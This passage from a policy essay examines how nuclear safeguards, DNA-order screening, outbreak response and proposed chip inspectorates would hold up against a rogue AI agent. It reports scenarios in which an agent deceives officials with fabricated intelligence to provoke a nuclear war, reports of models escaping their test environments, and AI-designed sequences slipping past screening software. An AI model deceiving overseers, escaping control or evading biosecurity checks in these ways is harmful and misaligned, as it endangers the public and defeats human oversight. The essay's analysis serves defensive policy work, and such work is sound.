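These promises reduce the danger from AI systems that governments install themselves, because a system without launch authority cannot misuse it. They do not stop an agent from breaking into nuclear systems, and they do little about one that feeds false information to the human in the loop. The 2022 American, British and French commitment goes furthest, since it requires human control over actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing one. This commitment may become harder to honour. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style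 safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems.

### Whether the law covers an AI with no human principal

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from "non-State actors". The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* explains that the obligations bind every state because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

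A rogue agent clearly fits the second half of the definition, because no state has authorised what it does. The first half is harder, because an AI is not an individual in ordinary legal usage, so it would have to count as an "entity", which the resolution does not define. The UN's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* stresses that the definition is broader than "terrorist", which favours including an AI. But in legal texts "entity" usually means an organisation, such as a company or an armed group. The resolution also requires governments to pass laws that prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring the weapons, and a court can't do much to punish a program. An AI could arguably be included, but that reading seems strained and would add little in practice.

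The resolution's most useful duties do not depend on the definition. Governments must account for weapons and related materials, protect them physically, and control borders and exports, no matter who might try to obtain the material. A vault built to meet these duties would obstruct an AI as well as a terrorist.

Governments must also ban people from assisting or financing a non-state actor's attempts to get the weapons. Suppose an AI with no human principal recruits a technician to machine plutonium. The resolution covers the technician whatever the AI's status, because the technician is an individual acting without a state's authority. It less clearly covers someone who only rents the AI computing power or moves its money. If the AI is not an "entity" and no one else is involved, that person may not have assisted a non-state actor. National laws could close this gap by banning the assistance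 no matter who receives it, but they would still be hard to apply to helpers who did not know what they were helping with.

Enforcement is left to governments. The Council created a committee to receive their reports, but no inspectorate.

### Starting a war without touching a weapon

Vaults, coded locks and isolated networks are passive safeguards. The two-person rule is largely passive too, since it requires no alarm, only two people who follow it. IAEA accounting is active, and its shortest target for detecting diverted material is one month. Keeping a human in the loop is partly passive, because the weapon stays where it is until a person acts, and partly active, because that person has to judge whether a warning is real. Resolution 1540 has no effect until governments implement it through physical barriers, which are passive, or through border checks and prosecutions, which are active.

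The passive layers protect the weapons and materials, so an agent might do better to try to influence the people who decide when to use the weapons. Strategists call a war between two nuclear-armed states a "catalytic nuclear war" if a third party deliberately provokes it. The third party is usually a smaller nuclear power, an ally of one side or a terrorist group. Panda (2026) argues in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that it could also be an AI agent.

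Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, wrote the essay after a summer in which AI agents had escaped containment during tests. He writes about "self-sovereign" AI, systems that pay for their own computing and so keep running without human involvement. He thinks a plausible case is getting closer, though he does not claim that one exists. RAND's nuclear scenarios had already included an AI that deceives decision-makers. Panda adds reasons an agent might try to cause a crisis, and ways it could do so without accessing a nuclear system.

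In one of his examples, an agent poses online as a human analyst of one country's missiles. Long before the crisis, it builds an excellent record, so journalists cite the account and a rival country's intelligence service quietly follows it. During the crisis, the agent publishes fabricated evidence that the first country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival's analysts take the claim seriously because the account has never been wrong. They conclude that they would have less warning of an attack, and their government raises the readiness of its forces.

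In other examples, an agent pays militias to start fighting along a disputed border between two nuclear powers, or sends false messages from one government to another over poorly secured networks. An agent might also have its own motive. For example, if two nuclear powers were competing to regulate the computing it ran on, it might carry out a cyberattack on one and frame the other to keep both busy.

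A rogue AI agent would need neither launch codes nor plutonium to do any of this. A human would still decide to fire, so the war would not break any pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

Such a plan may well fail. Governments have their own satellites and spies, and most crises between nuclear powers have ended without war. Panda notes that his false-analyst example assumes the rival is not using similarly capable AI to check the evidence. A far-sighted agent would also have a reason not to start a nuclear war, since it might destroy the data centres the agent runs on. That reason offers less protection if the agent wants only a crisis and misjudges how far it will escalate. Panda does not estimate how likely his examples are, and he concedes that their plausibility depends on assumptions about alignment and infrastructure. But they do show that keeping nuclear weapons out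 of an agent's reach is not enough to prevent it from causing a nuclear war.

The defences against this route are almost all active, and they may have very little time to work. If an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University considered this scenario. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Jiang proposed a ban on autonomous attacks on these systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

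A hotline would help most if each side believed what the other told it. A government whose rival says "that was a loose AI, not us" has reason to be sceptical, because a guilty government would say the same. Panda similarly argues that even if a state detects the agent during a crisis, it may fear that its adversary controls the agent. Reliable ways to trace an attack to its source would make a hotline much more useful, but tracing may take longer than the crisis allows.

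### The record up to 2026

No group outside government is known to have built or stolen a nuclear weapon. That is encouraging, although it is hard to tell how many have seriously tried. The clearest failures of nuclear safeguards have involved states.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had mostly been checking what Iraq told them about. After discoveries of undeclared material in several countries, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, about six years after the war exposed the problem. Governments that sign it provide more information and give inspectors wider access. A rogue agent would not declare its weapons work either,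 but it would lack the ministries, scientists and land that let Iraq get as far as it did.

Outsiders knew a great deal about North Korea's nuclear program but failed to enforce the rules. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration in the early 1990s. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A rogue AI agent without an army would be easier to act against than a state, if someone could find it.

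The wider nuclear regime was in poor condition in 2026. New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February. Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that American officials want a replacement that includes China. In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains legally binding.

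The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how Iran's nuclear programme derailed the final attempt at agreement. The United States accused Iran of denying inspectors access while stockpiling enriched uranium, and Iran condemned American and Israeli attacks on its territory. Whoever was to blame, inspectors need access to uranium to count it. Negotiators had already dropped from the draft a passage on human control of nuclear weapons.

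In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Vladimir Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

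This deterioration affects the people who would have to handle a crisis more than it affects the security of the weapons. The end of New START did not give anyone access to warheads or launch codes. But a larger arsenal at higher readiness leaves less time to check whether a warning is real, and a catalytic attack would exploit that. Ozimek cites a Pentagon estimate that China is heading for about 1,000 warheads by 2030. BusinessLIVE reported an earlier Pentagon prediction that China would probably hold much of its arsenal at higher readiness by then. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's next review conference is in 2031.

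## What pathogen safeguards would stop

Pathogens are harder to guard than plutonium because many occur in nature, a tiny sample can grow into a large one, and the genetic sequences of most are public. An AI agent trying to start an epidemic would still face several safeguards, which the table lists in the order the agent would reach them.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | Is it binding? | Where people come in |
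|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to listed pathogens | National governments | Yes, in countries that have such laws | Officials vet the staff who handle the pathogens |
| Laboratory biosafety levels | Laboratories, following national and WHO guidance | Depends on the country and often on who pays for the research | Staff have to follow the procedures |
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it | Mostly voluntary so far | Software checks the order, and staff review doubtful ones |
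| Surveillance | Hospitals, laboratories and public health agencies | Governments must report serious events to WHO | Usually a patient falls ill and a doctor orders a test |
| Outbreak response | National governments, with WHO coordinating | WHO's recommendations are only advice | At nearly every step |

### Registered laboratories

In the United States, a laboratory must register before it keeps any of several dozen "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed by law, including anthrax and Ebola. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access to them. Other countries keep their own lists, and no treaty requires them to match.

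An AI agent would need help from someone who had already passed such a check. Vetted people are occasionally dangerous even without an AI's encouragement. In 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory whose job involved working with anthrax.

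Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola, which staff handle in air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets. They are meant to prevent accidents, but a sealed room with controlled doors also keeps out thieves. Biosafety rules have no effect on a laboratory that ignores them. American authorities have sometimes discovered unlicensed laboratories only by chance, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

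These safeguards protect pathogens that are already in a laboratory. Only two sites officially hold smallpox, one in the United States and one in Russia. But Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the smallpox genome is freely available online, and that scientists have been able to make some viruses from synthetic DNA since 2002. Someone with enough skill might therefore make the virus without getting a sample from either site, which makes the companies that sell DNA an important chokepoint.

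### Screening DNA orders

Customers order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a text file. The supplier's software compares it with sequences from known dangerous organisms, and a specialist reviews any match. The supplier may also check that the customer is a real researcher with a plausible reason to order. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how leading companies agreed on a common procedure when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Most suppliers now belong, according to Stewart, but membership is voluntary. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises American health department guidance, which recommends similar checks to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

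The check on the sequence doesn't depend on who sent the order. The check on the customer is weaker against an AI, which might impersonate a researcher or deceive a real one into ordering on its behalf.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, explained in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight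 years. A benchtop machine must not run a job unless verified software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in Science, includes further criticisms from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy has no force outside the United States and that its rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. It encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but doesn't require them to. She adds that organisms can be modified without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified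 screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to carry it out.

Congress could extend screening to private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The rules would include audits, adversarial tests at random intervals, and a confidential system for spotting orders split among several suppliers. A company that broke them could face a penalty of up to $750,000.

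Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, as have scientists, technologists and former White House officials in HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). But by mid-November Congress had passed neither the Senate bill nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in 2027. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

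Other governments are at a similar stage. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory, but the European Parliament and member governments must still approve it. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

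Partial coverage is a particular problem with an agent that can contact every supplier in the world in an afternoon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both goals, an agent could look for the remaining suppliers. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers those are.

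### Why lists miss new threats

Most screening checks whether an ordered sequence resembles that of a known threat. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework counted a sequence as a concern if its best match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. This should work well for smallpox. Stewart lists three kinds of order that it could miss: a mild pathogen made more dangerous, a dangerous one in disguise, and one unlike anything in nature. The last is the hardest to catch because it can't be on a list of known pathogens.

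Nuclear inspectors have an easier task here, because only a few materials can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Biology has no such fixed list.

A Microsoft-led team tested the weakness in a 2025 study in Science, reported in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The software did not catch them consistently, and a small fraction still got through after its developers repaired it. The team made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. It also withheld some of the data and asked an independent organisation to decide who could see it.

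In this case the defenders found the flaw first and fixed it before publishing it. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, praised the work but asked which flaws nobody has found yet. A rogue agent that discovered one would have no reason to report it. Someone therefore has to keep looking for flaws, write the repairs and make sure that suppliers install them. This makes screening an active safeguard over a few years, although it resembles a passive one on any given day because the software rejects an order without anyone raising an alarm.

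Screening can also judge a sequence by what it would do, rather than by what it resembles. The 2024 framework was due to adopt this standard on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the promised guidance eleven days before the deadline. In November the White House replaced the whole framework, and NIST must now decide which sequences are a concern. American rules on risky research have moved in the same direction. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that a July 2026 policy covers any biological agent that could produce certain dangerous results, whereas earlier rules applied mainly to named pathogens. The new policy also works mostly through federal funding.

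Judging function is difficult because biologists often cannot predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. A broader test may also flag more legitimate orders, which the supplier must pay staff to review. But an attacker would also not know whether a wholly new design works and would have to test it, which takes time and a laboratory. AI may reduce that uncertainty. In August 2026, Science published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to the Hindustan Times. These viruses infect only bacteria, and designing one that spreads between people would probably be much harder.

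### From a design to a laboratory

An agent that had a design would still have to turn it into DNA. Brady, Lee and colleagues at RAND tested part of this step in *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026, summarised in *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis*, 2026). They gave eight AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a simulated benchtop synthesiser and asked them to design DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein and for a segment of an influenza virus. Older models repeatedly made an error that would have ruined the result. The three most recent, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reliably produced designs that passed every check, including expert review. The researchers also had one model's design for the fluorescent protein made in a laboratory, and the bacteria that received it glowed green.

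Four of the eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every request that involved influenza, so those two succeeded only with the harmless protein. The RAND team warned against relying on the refusals, since it had made no serious attempt to get round them. Refusals are even less reassuring with a rogue agent. Developers train models to refuse in order to stop users from misusing them, and an agent that has escaped its developers' intentions in other ways may no longer refuse. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so current ones can probably do the tasks at least as well.

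Laboratory work is a separate obstacle. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, or roughly four people and five if the groups were about equal in size. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit.

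A lack of practical know-how was probably not the only cause of the failures. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Better models could correct that advice much sooner than they could teach a beginner to handle cells. An agent could also recruit an expert instead, although an expert would be more likely to recognise what the work was for.

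### Chokepoints and automated laboratories

If models can produce the designs, the physical steps become more important. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black and published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that safeguards inside biological AI models will not last. Many of these models are free to download, and AI coding agents are making it easier for people without specialist training to remove their safeguards. Coding agents have more trouble getting around DNA screening and oversight of remote laboratories, which apply where a digital design becomes a physical object. The paper still recommends using both kinds of safeguard.

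The argument is convincing about the DNA itself, which is physical and can't be downloaded. It is less convincing about the supplier's decision to ship it, because suppliers rely mostly on software to make that decision, and the Microsoft study showed that AI designs could get past it. DNA supply will remain a chokepoint only if the people who maintain the software keep up with the people or agents trying to fool it.

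Righetti and colleagues suggest guarding data as well. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train. The database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If dangerous models also need data that only laboratories can produce, restricting access to new datasets on pathogens would slow down anyone trying to build one, including an AI. They think the need for such data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are quite uncertain. The restrictions would not affect data that is already public.

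Automation may weaken the physical chokepoints too. In a cloud laboratory, robots run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, so an agent that used one would not have to recruit a technician who might become suspicious. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients for making a protein and cut the cost of the ingredients from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. According to the Hindustan Times, people still had to keep the laboratory running. They might notice a strange request, but they could well miss one among 36,000 samples.

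Cloud laboratories have one security advantage, because each company runs many customers' experiments in one place and can check the customers, screen their instructions and keep records. Benchtop synthesisers put similar capability in thousands of rooms, where the only safeguard may be software in a machine the attacker owns. A government that wanted to preserve the chokepoint would find cloud laboratories easier to inspect. Physical controls will probably outlast the safeguards inside AI models, but only if governments extend those controls to each new kind of machine.

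### Noticing an outbreak and responding

If the earlier safeguards failed, detection would usually begin with a sick person. A doctor notices something odd and orders a test, a laboratory identifies the pathogen, and a public health agency looks for more cases. Some agencies also test sewage for pathogens, which can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor. An AI agent that broke into hospital computers might delay detection by falsifying records, but it could not stop patients from arriving.

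Responding to an outbreak also doesn't require knowing whether an AI was involved. Doctors treat an infection the same way whatever its origin, which helps because origins are difficult to prove. After anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been along a line downwind of a military plant.

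WHO's International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, but by then an infection may have been spreading for weeks. WHO can also pick up unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. But it cannot send investigators without the government's consent, and it cannot penalize a government for reporting late.

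The World Health Assembly adopted another treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries still have to finish an annex on sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and the resulting vaccines and treatments. It was due in May 2026. After a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they plan three more sessions between January and March. Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement.

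The United States will probably not be among them. It left WHO in January 2026 and has rejected the 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations. Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet, also notes this in its critical article *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

The agreement would help most with the response. Tarde's *OMS alerta para urgência de tratado global sobre pandemias* reports that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said many countries waited for vaccines during COVID-19 while others secured more doses than they needed. He thinks this caused deaths and prolonged the pandemic. Gronvall would spend more on vaccine research and on preparing hospitals, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics. These measures can reduce deaths, but unlike a locked freezer, they start to work only after people are ill.

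### A ban without inspectors

Governments negotiated for years over adding declarations and inspection visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Members have agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many do not, and nobody checks what they submit. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

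The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which included the plant in Sverdlovsk. Such programmes matter for rogue agents because they bring together dangerous pathogens and people who know how to use them, out of sight of foreign inspectors. The IAEA does not inspect nuclear warheads either, but other governments know roughly how many there are and who has them.

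Better inspections would help only up to a point. Inspectors can notice missing plutonium because a bomb needs kilograms of it. Someone could take an invisible amount of a virus from a laboratory and grow more, and the laboratory's stock would look the same. The equipment is also ambiguous, since the same tank can grow microbes for a weapon or a vaccine. Enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant, whereas a university department can afford much of the equipment used in biology, and companies in many countries sell it.

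Even so, attacks have been rare. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons but killed no one with them. Twist Bioscience, a leading supplier of DNA, has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. Its head of biosecurity, James Diggans, told WBHM that the number of people really attempting misuse "may be very close to zero".

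That record is less reassuring about AI agents than about people. It may partly reflect how few people want to start an epidemic, and we can infer little from their motives about what a rogue agent would want. The record also means that the screening system has rarely been tested against a determined opponent.

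## The case for building similar institutions for AI agents

Even if locks on warheads and checks on DNA orders all work, an agent that has escaped its operators can still run, copy itself and defraud people. Some researchers and executives therefore want institutions that would find and stop such agents, and most of their designs are modeled on the institutions that already deal with nuclear weapons and disease.

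| | Inspectorate | Deterrence and hotlines | Outbreak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The IAEA | Cold war nuclear strategy | WHO and national health agencies |
| What people try to control | Uranium and plutonium | A rival government's decisions | The spread of an infection |
| How they notice a breach | Records, samples, cameras and seals | Spies, satellites and radar | Doctors, laboratories and sewage tests |
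| Who acts | The IAEA's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council | The threatened government | Health agencies, with advice from WHO |
| AI counterpart | Inspectors who count AI chips and check large data centres | Threats to sabotage reckless AI projects, and a direct line between governments | Duties to report a rogue agent, isolate it and warn others |

### Counting chips

Training a leading AI model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares these chips to enriched uranium because each is essential to the finished product. Few actors have enough of the chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of this computing power.

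In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body, similar to the IAEA, to oversee superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the IAEA was a frequent model for new institutions.

Under such an inspectorate, chip makers might record who buys each advanced chip. Owners of data centres above an agreed size would declare how many chips each one holds and what they are for. Inspectors would compare these declarations with sales records and electricity use, visit sites to count the machines, and investigate any gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building location tracking into the chips. The tracking is mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but it could also make it easier for a government to find and switch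 off chips running a rogue agent.

Several proposals would make access to chips conditional, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Hatz describes one, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together withhold chips from countries that did not join. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed a treaty under which only states with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips.

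Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, revisit a more radical idea, the Baruch Plan. The United States proposed in 1946 that an international organisation control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Countries left out of a club of chip-owning states could see the club in much the same way. China, for one, is unlikely to accept a plan that preserves an American lead.

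Another proposal would give chips a coded lock like the permissive action links in nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, to see whether rivals could share such locks for AI. He found that trust mattered most for the more complex technologies, because engineers who explain how such a device works may reveal other secrets. Rivals might therefore share a simple lock more easily than a complex one.

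### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In September 2026, Foreign Affairs published an essay arguing that the nuclear system is a poor template for AI. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, summarizes its main objections, most of which other critics have also made.

Inspectors can track nuclear material much better than they can track the parts of an AI system, partly because software can be copied freely. An inventory can show that plutonium has been stolen, but it would not show that someone had copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because the original stays in place.

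Governments designed nuclear weapons and still control them, but private companies build most AI, under commercial pressure and at a pace that governments struggle to match. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. A chief executive can likewise decide to release a model that may harm millions, although the harm would come later and through other people's use of it.

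AI is also general-purpose. Nuclear inspectors can look for signs that a civilian programme has turned military, such as uranium enriched well beyond what its power stations need. But a data centre that trains a customer service assistant looks the same as one that trains a system for breaking into computers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the nuclear comparison encourages people to expect more control over the spread of models than governments can deliver.

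Finally, AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. By the time the essay was written, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. The disclosures caused alarm in Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had done no large-scale damage. According to the essay, they will probably not produce the lasting political pressure that an oversight system needs.

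This objection is probably right about the politics of 2026, but a disaster would not be enough either. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of Hiroshima. The IAEA opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the bombing.

The essay also questions how much credit the nuclear institutions deserve. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian version of the essay, gives the examples. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough and got it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* looks at similar history and concludes, more hopefully, that most countries weighed the pros and cons and decided they did not want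 nuclear weapons. Neither explanation helps much with AI, because nearly every government and large company wants more of it.

Defenders of an inspectorate reply that it would count chips, which cannot copy themselves. A handful of companies make the advanced ones, in factories that cost billions of dollars. Mauricio Baker, in a study of nuclear arms control that Hatz reviews, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but they see two limits. Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store is harder to detect, and once someone has released a model's weights, controlling the chips that trained it may no longer matter much.

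The second limit is especially serious for rogue agents, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose a copy of an agent needed 16 chips and hid in a data centre with 100,000. It would use less than 0.02 per cent of the chips, and an inspector who counted them would find them all present. To catch the agent, someone would have to look at what the chips were doing, which is more intrusive and would expose customers' secrets.

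The inspectors would also have to keep lowering their threshold. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA can use the same 8 kg threshold every year. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A threshold that catches only the largest projects today would miss equally capable ones in a few years, unless the inspectors lowered it and visited many more sites.

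Chip counting could still help governments stop or supervise the training of a dangerous system before there was anything to escape. It would also make it harder for an escaped agent to train a much more capable successor, since that would take a large share of a big data centre, and whoever was paying for the machines would probably notice. An inspectorate would therefore be much better at preventing dangerous agents, and at limiting how powerful they become, than at tracking down those that have already escaped.

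Hatz thinks critics expect too much of the nuclear comparison. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful, and bold proposals are easier to discuss now because governments once seriously discussed the Baruch Plan. She also finds researchers more optimistic about domestic safety rules than about international institutions. Nuclear power regulators require operators to show that a plant's risks stay below a set limit, and Akash Wasil and colleagues would require the same of AI developers. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda also call governing AI at home the more urgent task. A national government can already order inspections of data centres on its own territory, whereas an international inspectorate would first need a treaty.

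### Sabotage and hotlines

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will restrain one another without a treaty. If one country builds a superintelligence, it may lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and be able to dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project early. They could secretly degrade a training run and, if that failed, launch cyberattacks on the data centre or bomb it. A government that expects this has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and believe the major AI powers are already close to it because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage.

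They do not expect it to remain stable without effort. Governments would need to tell one another how they would respond to each kind of provocation. They would also need to build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid striking by mistake.

A government that fears sabotage may take more care over what it builds. After an agent escapes, the threat of sabotage would no longer help much, but sabotage itself might. If the agent were running in one known data centre and the country that built it could not or would not shut it down, a rival could try to sabotage the data centre. If the agent had copies on rented machines in 20 countries, the same attack would destroy only one copy and might start a war.

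It is also harder to define a provocation in AI. Everyone recognises a nuclear explosion, but governments could disagree for months about whether a rival was training a model to gain dominance or to improve a chatbot. In nuclear strategy, each side also tries to protect its weapons from a first strike. Hatz's review includes a proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues to apply this to AI, with states threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. Such threats would make sabotage more dangerous, and so make threats of sabotage less credible.

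The cold war is only partly reassuring about deterrence. The Foreign Affairs essay recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons went to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Andreas Kluth, in the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, doubts that AI rivals will be even that stable. He compares them to drivers in a game of chicken, speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Rivals can learn to cooperate over many rounds, as the superpowers eventually did, but AI may be changing too quickly for them to settle into a pattern.

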